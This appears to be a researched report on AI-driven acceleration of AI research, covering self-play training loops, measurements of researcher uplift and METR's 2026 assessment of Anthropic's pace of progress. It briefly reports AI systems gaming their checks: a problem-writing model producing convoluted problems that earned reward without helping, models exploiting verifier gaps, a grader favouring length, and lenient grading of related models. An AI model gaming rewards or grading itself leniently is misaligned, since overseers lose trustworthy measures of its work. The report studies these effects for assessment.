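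Stricter checking is not always better, because it may leave too few examples to train on. Some variation in the answers also helps, because when a model's answers hardly vary, the ones that pass are mostly on questions it could already answer.

An exact verifier removes the limit set by bias, but the gains still shrink because each round corrects a fraction of the remaining error. Both papers also keep the task fixed, so the gains end once the model has learned it. Continued progress would require harder tasks and a verifier that works on them.

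### Gains per round in recent experiments

In most published experiments, improvement levels off within a few rounds. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trained a model to write spreadsheet formulas, and *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used self-play on research questions, planning and writing. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 rounds of self-play in mathematics with the most common answer as the only check.

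| Task | Gain per round, in percentage points or benchmark points | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formulas | 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 | Levelled off after round 3 |
| Research, planning and writing | 2.0, 2.2, 1.2 | Experiment ended after round 3 |
| Mathematics with majority voting | 0.7 in round 3, 0.7 in round 4 | Fell 14 points by round 15 |

The decline in mathematics resembled model collapse. Between rounds 4 and 15, the number of different correct solutions the model found per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4, and the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75% to 56%. Wang and colleagues found the same rise, plateau and decline in all six methods they tested, including one that checks answers by running code, so a verifier did not prevent the decline by itself. When they stopped their own improved method early and then added outside data, its average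 mathematics score rose by another 2 points.

A model can keep changing without improving if its behaviour isn't tested. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. About 30% of the distinct words were new each time, but the researchers measured no change in behaviour.

Exact checking doesn't prevent a plateau either. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite Lean proofs, and most of the gains came in the first two or three rounds. Bailey and colleagues found one cause of plateaus in self-play. Over long runs, the problem writer learned to produce long, convoluted statements. These earned a high reward because they were hard but solvable, but they didn't help the solver with the target problems.

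They therefore added a third copy of the model to score each new problem for its clarity and its relevance to an unsolved one. Training then continued to help for 200 rounds, and the estimated long-run share of problems solved was 7% higher than with reinforcement learning alone. The model, which has 7 billion parameters, eventually solved more of the problems than one with 671 billion, but the comparison favours the smaller model because it had trained on these problems throughout, while the larger one had four attempts at each. Even in this run, the share of problems solved fits a curve that levels off at about 67%.

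Training on more tasks helps, but slowly. *SWE-growth* (2026) trained a model on programming problems derived from 101, 400 or 1,000 source tasks. The model scored 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3% respectively on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, so ten times as many tasks added 1.3 points. The largest set gave the lowest score on a separate test of work in a computer terminal.

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and kept the method fixed. Between rounds, a leading laboratory can improve the verifier, commission new tasks and start from a larger model, so its progress may not level off at the same point. Anyone assessing that progress would then need to separate the effect of these changes from the effect of the generated data.

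### Three questions for an assessor

1. **Is there a reliable verifier?** Its error rate matters most on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only 5% of the time, the figure is 28%. An assessor should therefore measure errors on problems at the edge of the model's ability, and measure them again after training, when the model may have learned to exploit gaps in the check.

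2. **Is there a supply of new tasks at the right difficulty?** Kwan and colleagues kept only tasks on which the solver's average score was between 20% and 80%. If the share of new tasks in that range falls each round, the supply is running out. Wang and colleagues offer an earlier warning. They train a small model on one round's data and test how well it predicts the next. When the new data is no harder to predict than the old, it contains little that is new. In all six methods, this happened one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

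3. **Does the gain per round hold up?** If each gain is a fixed fraction r of the one before, all future gains add up to the latest gain multiplied by r/(1 − r). In Kwan and colleagues' experiment, the gain fell from 2.2 points in round 2 to 1.2 in round 3, so r was about 0.55. If r stayed there, further rounds would add only about 1.5 points in total. The assessor should use fresh tests that are far from their maximum score, and should count the time and compute each round takes. A constant gain from rounds of constant length is steady progress. Acceleration requires bigger gains or shorter rounds.

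Mathematics and programming do better on the first two questions than other work does. A proof checker is almost never wrong, costs little to run, and can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. In Bailey and colleagues' system, the model that wrote problems only had to write statements, because Lean checked the proofs. For a programming task, a model would also have to write tests, which may miss errors. For a robotics task, it would have to supply a simulated world and a way to score success.

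Mathematics may also have a very large supply of new tasks. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) proved that self-play can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially if theorems are sufficiently well connected. That would be fast growth at a constant percentage rate, not acceleration, and many of the theorems could be needlessly complicated variations. The third question is harder to answer, even for mathematics and programming, because none of these experiments sustained an undiminished gain for more than a few rounds.

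Models can also improve at tasks without clear answers. In Kwan and colleagues' system, a fixed copy of the original model graded the answers of the model being trained, the solver. It used marking criteria it had written from a document the solver had not seen. After three rounds, results on open-ended tasks were similar to or better than those from training on about 9,000 curated prompts. The documents supplied the new information, and the quality of the marking criteria was the main limit. The grader also tended to give longer answers higher marks, so the researchers had to penalise length.

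Such criteria work best when a document contains most of what a good answer needs. No such document exists for a new research direction, and the only reliable check may be an expensive experiment. The data loop is therefore more likely to speed up the programming in AI research than the choice of what to investigate.

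## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI researchers

Better programming models speed up AI research only if they raise researchers' useful output. Estimates of this uplift for late 2025 and early 2026 range from 1.04x to 4x. Measurement errors explain much of the spread, but people also use "uplift" to mean different quantities.

### What a fourfold gain could mean

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post from an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes several things a company might mean by a fourfold gain from AI:

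- The staff achieve as much as they would without AI if they did everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the speed.
- They achieve as much as a staff four times as large would without AI.
- The tasks they finished last week would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI does most of the work, measured for example by its share of the lines of code.

Making researchers four times faster is worth much more than having four times as many of them, because extra people have to divide the work and keep each other informed. Speedup estimates based on the tasks researchers did last week can be even higher, because those tasks include work that nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

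METR separates how much AI speeds up a researcher's tasks from how much it raises the value of her work, and the research loop depends on the gain in value. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week analysing data. With AI, the analysis takes 20 hours, and while she waits for the next experiment she spends the other 20 building a dashboard that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's tasks would have taken 140 hours without AI, so she completed them 3.5 times as fast. If the dashboard is worth only as much as 10 hours of her old analysis, the value of her week rose from 40 hours of that analysis to 50, which is 1.25 times as much.

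| Instrument | What it measures | Usual error | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Time per task with and without AI | Too low | Developers refuse to join, withhold tasks or abandon those they must do by hand |
| Survey | Users' own estimates | Too high | Estimates exceed measured gains or change with the wording |
| Count of code | Lines added per person | Too high | Code grows much faster than finished research |
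| Test on a research task | Results on a fixed problem with a score | Too high for research as a whole | Gains shrink on well-optimised programs or larger models |
| Share of work AI leads | How much of the work AI directs | Either way | The share changes with the rater or the definition of "lead" |

### METR's trials with open-source developers

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools they used are now several generations old, so the trial is mainly useful today as evidence about how reliable self-reports are.

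The second trial began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, which corresponds to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR called the data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers had refused to take part. They did not want to do half their work without AI, so the trial probably missed many of the people who gain most from using it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this problem worse.

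Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would save one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four. Using AI on all ten would cut the total from 100 hours to 62, making the developer 1.6 times as fast. If the developer withholds the four tasks where AI helps most, the remaining six take 60 hours by hand and 54 with AI, so the measured speed-up is only 1.1 times.

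Some developers also abandoned tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, because people worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but the trial can't show by how much.

Assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI would stop them from withholding particular tasks. But AI enthusiasts would be even less likely to join, and the trial would be worse at detecting small effects. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also prevent withholding, but the trial would then test work that the developers hadn't chosen. Neither design would measure how much AI helps researchers at a leading laboratory unless such researchers took part.

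### What users report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about how much AI increased the value and speed of their work. One of its three questions about value asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, and the median reported speedup was 3x.

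On one of the value questions, respondents estimated their gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. They forecast 2.5 for March 2027, a smaller proportional rise than in the previous year.

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI made them about 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast with it, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If people who report doubling their speed overestimate by the same factor, they are working only about 1.3 times as fast. The error may be smaller now, because some of it came from the developers' inexperience with AI tools.

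METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR tentatively attributes this to staff knowing about the earlier overestimates and adjusting their answers. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample wasn't representative.

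Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that its models were not about to automate research. In its review, METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so one answer could change the result by more than 5 percentage points.

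METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. Asking whether a model can replace a researcher is therefore a poor way to measure uplift. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low, but it based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

In March, Anthropic polled a larger group of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded tasks like the dashboard. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys consider how long their current tasks would take by hand, which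 measures speed. The fourfold estimate is closer to the median speed gain in METR's survey than to the gains in value.

### Counting code at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. Anthropic calculated the share by dividing the merged lines it could attribute to Claude by all merged lines. This method misses some of Claude's code, and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders had given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code.

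A high share of AI-written code does not imply a large productivity gain. Redwood Research argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This is an average over everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it could change if occasional contributors stopped coding or staff in other jobs started.

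Together, the two figures suggest that Claude's true share was higher than 80%. If Claude wrote only 80% of eight times as much code, the other 20% was 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude are unlikely to be typing more code than before, so a lot of that 20% was probably machine-written too.

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In its own example, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had never thought them worth that much of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of work would overstate the gain.

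*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual employees' output rose as they adopted AI tools. Following the same people over time gives better evidence than a company-wide average, because changes in who works at the company cannot affect the result. However, people may adopt a tool just when they have work that suits it. The paper also reports that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so more output need not mean more finished work.

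### Kwa's estimate from the eightfold rise

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would imply for research. The assumptions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them. He began with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

research output = (code output)^β × (other output)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable, and assumed that AI gave no help with anything else. The uplift is then

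8^0.5 = 2.83

In this model, each doubling of code multiplies research output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. An eightfold rise in code is three doublings, so it multiplies output by 1.41³, or about 2.8.

The formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, so its elasticity of substitution is always 1. This elasticity measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa tried other values, assuming researchers divide their time as productively as possible.

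| Elasticity | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. When code is a poor substitute, researchers shift time away from coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast. When it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. These effects nearly cancel when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to eight.

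The estimate is much more sensitive to β and to the quality of the code. Kwa's calculation so far treats every line as equally useful, but AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a central value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. Some of the new code may also add almost nothing to research. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks, and code that redoes all of a project's statistics for a single check.

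The table shows the results of the Cobb-Douglas formula for three measures of the rise in useful code. The last row gives the result if half of the code left after correcting for length is worthless.

| Rise in useful code | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×, counting every line equally | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.29 |
| 4.4×, corrected for length | 1.56 | 2.09 | 2.81 |
| 2.2×, with half of that worthless | 1.26 | 1.48 | 1.73 |

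Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the rise. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and then more than tripled within two quarters. He thinks the newer models' code is not much longer for the same job. When he assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the uplift fell only to between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything besides coding, the basic estimate would rise to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

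Redwood's guess in April was much lower, about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering. Redwood thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the gain closer to 1.5 than to 4. The disagreement with Kwa is smaller than it looks, since the formula gives 1.48 if code is 1.83 times as long and half of it is worthless. Anthropic could settle the matter by taking random samples of code from 2024 and 2026, removing unnecessary lines, and asking researchers which changes had affected a later result.

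Events since April favour the higher estimates. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times. Those figures measure the pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power, so they can't be compared directly with Kwa's 2.83. Neither Kwa nor Redwood thought a fourfold uplift likely.

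### Tests on research tasks

A test with a fixed goal avoids the problem of low-value work, because every model does the same task. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

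The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the program was at the start, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real training speed-ups. The best agents in METR's July test gained only slightly more than 1% on the heavily optimised NanoGPT program. Anthropic's test is good evidence that Claude improved at this kind of work, but weak evidence of how much it speeds up research.

A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer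 cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic tested models' judgement at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

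The comparison favours the models because Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten is a bad choice, Mythos Preview would do better in roughly a quarter of all decisions. It could still be useful as an adviser if researchers can recognise its good suggestions, which this test did not measure.

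### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic estimated this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and a model could be too generous when judging work by a closely related one. People should therefore check a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measure.

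The share of projects Claude leads can also rise more suddenly than Claude's abilities. Suppose the amount of a typical project that Claude does grows steadily from 30% to 60%, and a rater says Claude leads once it does more than half. The share of projects Claude leads could then go from almost nothing to a majority within months. So the jump from under 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much.

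Converting the share into uplift requires an estimate of how valuable the work is. Suppose people still do 100 units of work and Claude leads another 35, a share of 35/135, or 26%. If Claude's units need no supervision, the uplift is 1.35 when they are as valuable as the others and 1.035 when they are a tenth as valuable. This calculation leaves out Claude's help with the work that people lead, so the true uplift could be well above 1.35.

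### The code figures for September

Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The filing may define contributions differently from the June report, which counted merged code, so a change in definition could explain part of the rise from eightfold.

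Kwa's method becomes unreliable for a 45-fold increase. With β still at 0.5, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 6.7, but the result now depends heavily on the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.5 would give an uplift of 3.7 and require AI to make coding about 550 times faster. An elasticity of 2 would give an uplift of 12.2 and require researchers to spend 96% of their time coding. Neither seems plausible, so much of the new code is probably worth far less per line than code from 2024. The 45-fold figure shows how widely Anthropic uses agents, but it is a poor basis for estimating uplift.

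### Evidence from other companies

OpenAI and Google have published data on the length of tasks that AI completes inside their companies, which Naam compared with benchmark results. Those data measure what the models can do, and converting them into uplift requires knowing how much of the work would have happened anyway. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Applying Anthropic's figures to the whole industry assumes that its rivals use AI about as heavily and benefit as much.

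## Assessing acceleration inside one company: METR at Anthropic in 2026

Uplift estimates cannot show whether more productive researchers produce better models sooner. That requires records of the models, including unreleased ones, and of the computing power and staff used to build them. Anthropic gave METR access to such records in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct test so far of whether AI is speeding up AI development. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

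### What METR could examine

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any increase came from AI. The work ran for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared separate metrics for pre-training and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

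METR worked only from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) considers the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees an especially useful record. Outsiders see only release dates, which can hide an acceleration. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, each 5 points better than the last, but waits two months to release the first, four to release the second and six to release the third. Scores rise by 15 points a year inside the company, but the public gets a new model only every six months and sees a rise of 10 points a year.

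METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

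### How much faster the scores rose

METR's main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives its estimates of how fast capabilities have grown since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
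| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | – |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The last row is a judgement about well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a program or a model can grade. It also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most but not all of the METR team agreed with the judgement.

The 95% interval in the first row leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters more as models approach the maximum benchmark scores, because only a few very hard problems then separate the best models, and the estimated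 gap between two models depends on how hard those problems are assumed to be. If the earlier trend was 15 points a year, close to Anthropic's own estimate in April, the current rate could be between 16.5 points a year, which would hardly count as an acceleration, and 43.5.

The unreleased models also helped show whether progress had sped up or jumped once. In April, the case for a faster rate rested entirely on Claude Mythos Preview, which might have been a single jump. After a jump of 8 points, later models would stay 8 points above the old trend line. If the rate had instead risen from 15 points a year to 1.9 times that, the gap would keep growing and reach 13.5 points after a year. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. The newest internal models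 raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each new model.

That is good evidence against a single jump, but it does not show that the rate is still rising. METR compared one year with the period before it, and it would have found the same result if the rate had risen once and stayed at the higher level.

### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

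The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is the main reason to doubt that the Anthropic figure applies to the whole industry. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's real rate.

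The first explanation requires only a modest error in the earlier rate. If that rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, and the current rate is 28.5, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4. This explanation would also fit the public record of 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic's models were behind the leaders on Epoch AI's index.

Measures that cover the whole industry do not show that the pace of progress has doubled since October 2025. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. A doubled pace would have cut the doubling time of METR's time horizon from about three months in January to a month and a half, but the November figure was 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues, who carried out the November update, used different tasks and evaluated only public models, so the comparison cannot rule out a faster pace inside Anthropic.

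Both findings could be right for a while if Anthropic started from behind. Suppose the industry's best score is 150 and rises by 15 points a year, while Anthropic's starts at 140 and rises by 28. Anthropic catches up after about nine months. After that, the industry's best score must rise at Anthropic's pace once the company releases its best models. If Epoch AI's index is still gaining only 14 points a year in late 2027, either Anthropic's acceleration has ended or the AECI overstated it.

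### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

METR first looked for other causes. Anthropic's records showed how much compute it had used for training, and METR was confident that faster growth in that compute did not explain the acceleration. This removes the most obvious rival explanation, but a company can also speed up by hiring more researchers, buying better data or giving its staff more compute for experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

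The timing also limits how much of the acceleration AI can explain. Scores began to rise faster in late 2025, but Anthropic estimated that Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026. METR therefore thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part at the start. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the same distinction between what started the acceleration and what now sustains it. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence.

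One simple reading applies the 80% to the increase in the pace of progress. If progress was once 1 unit a year and is now 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the additional unit, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. The table shows the same calculation for the lower and higher rates that METR said would not surprise it.

| Pace compared with before | Pace without AI | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
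| 2 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.14 |

In the interviews, one researcher described a plausible way AI could have this effect. The researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. This account does not show how many of the additional ideas improved a model.

A stronger test would check whether work sped up more where AI helps a lot than where it helps little, as it should have if AI is the cause. METR might have been able to make this comparison, since it saw separate metrics for pre-training and reinforcement learning, but the public version gives no acceleration or attribution figures for individual stages of training. There was also no control group of Anthropic researchers working without AI. EconoTimes reports that METR said it had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's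 staff disagreed about it.

In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, partly because people had given their answers little thought. An individual's speed also differs from the company's rate of progress, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait days for a training run. The two figures need not conflict, since Cotra calculates that doubling the overall pace would require researchers to do their own work roughly ten times faster.

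People still did the most important research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also found nothing that would clearly stop a further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says this finding covers the next year, and Chan and Huamani mention computing power and data as two limits that METR considered. The finding is hard to reconcile with the industry-wide chip shortage unless Anthropic expects to secure enough chips or to need fewer for each improvement. Readers cannot tell which, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

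### How much the redactions matter

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details were confidential and could help its competitors speed up. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

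The redactions therefore weaken the conclusion about causes more than the conclusion that progress is faster. Readers can see the AECI estimate, its interval and how it changes under other assumptions, so they can judge how strong the evidence for a faster rate is. The evidence about causes would probably consist of details about which methods improved the models and by how much, which competitors would most like to know. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted, so readers cannot check the 80% figure.

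METR's judgment is still some evidence. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AI did or did not cause most of the acceleration, and expects that METR would credit AI 80% of the time if it were the main cause and 40% of the time if it were not. METR's verdict then doubles the odds, so the reader should move from 50% to 67%. Seeing the evidence might have justified 95%, or no change at all. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them, so even someone with full access should not be nearly certain.

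METR's overall judgement of about 2 already takes the AECI estimate of 1.9 into account, so the two figures are not independent evidence.

It is hard to say whether a finding of rapid acceleration would serve Anthropic's interests. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome fast progress. The finding would also support the call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. But it could oblige the company to admit that it had crossed one of its own safety thresholds. METR disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its criticism may be restrained.

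Brinsa quotes a response from Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was difficult to determine by how much. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anthropic had promised a report on the pace of progress, but does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

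### Anthropic's August report and its threshold

Anthropic had already estimated in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements in its models.

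METR could compare the public version with a private one, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording was true of 1.97, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3.

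METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR (2026) had mainly objected in its review of the February report that the evidence was too weak to support the conclusion.

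The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about which safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic has reached "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
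2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This is a comparison with the past, whereas the statement in the August report, as Benzinga describes it, compared the pace of Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI. On METR's central figures, progress is twice as fast as before but only about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI. If those figures are right, Anthropic could truthfully say that AI had not yet doubled its pace, even though its models were improving at the rate named in the first condition.

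The result also depends on the past period used for comparison. METR compared the latest year with March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, but the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, a current rate of 28.5 would be 1.6 times as fast, well short of the threshold. Other parts of the wording make the threshold easier to cross, because an expected doubling is enough and the link to AI only has to be plausible.

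Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The evidence makes that plausible, especially since the policy counts expected progress, but the AECI estimates alone cannot settle the question because they range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the threshold is two.

### How researchers and commentators reacted

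Some researchers, such as Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a much smaller effect. Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years and said it was evidence that very powerful AI would arrive much earlier than most outside researchers had projected.

Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result and changed his views only slightly. He was more surprised that METR's own staff had not expected it. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same, he wrote, and about six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. But these company statements do not independently support METR's figure, because they come from the people who supplied METR's data.

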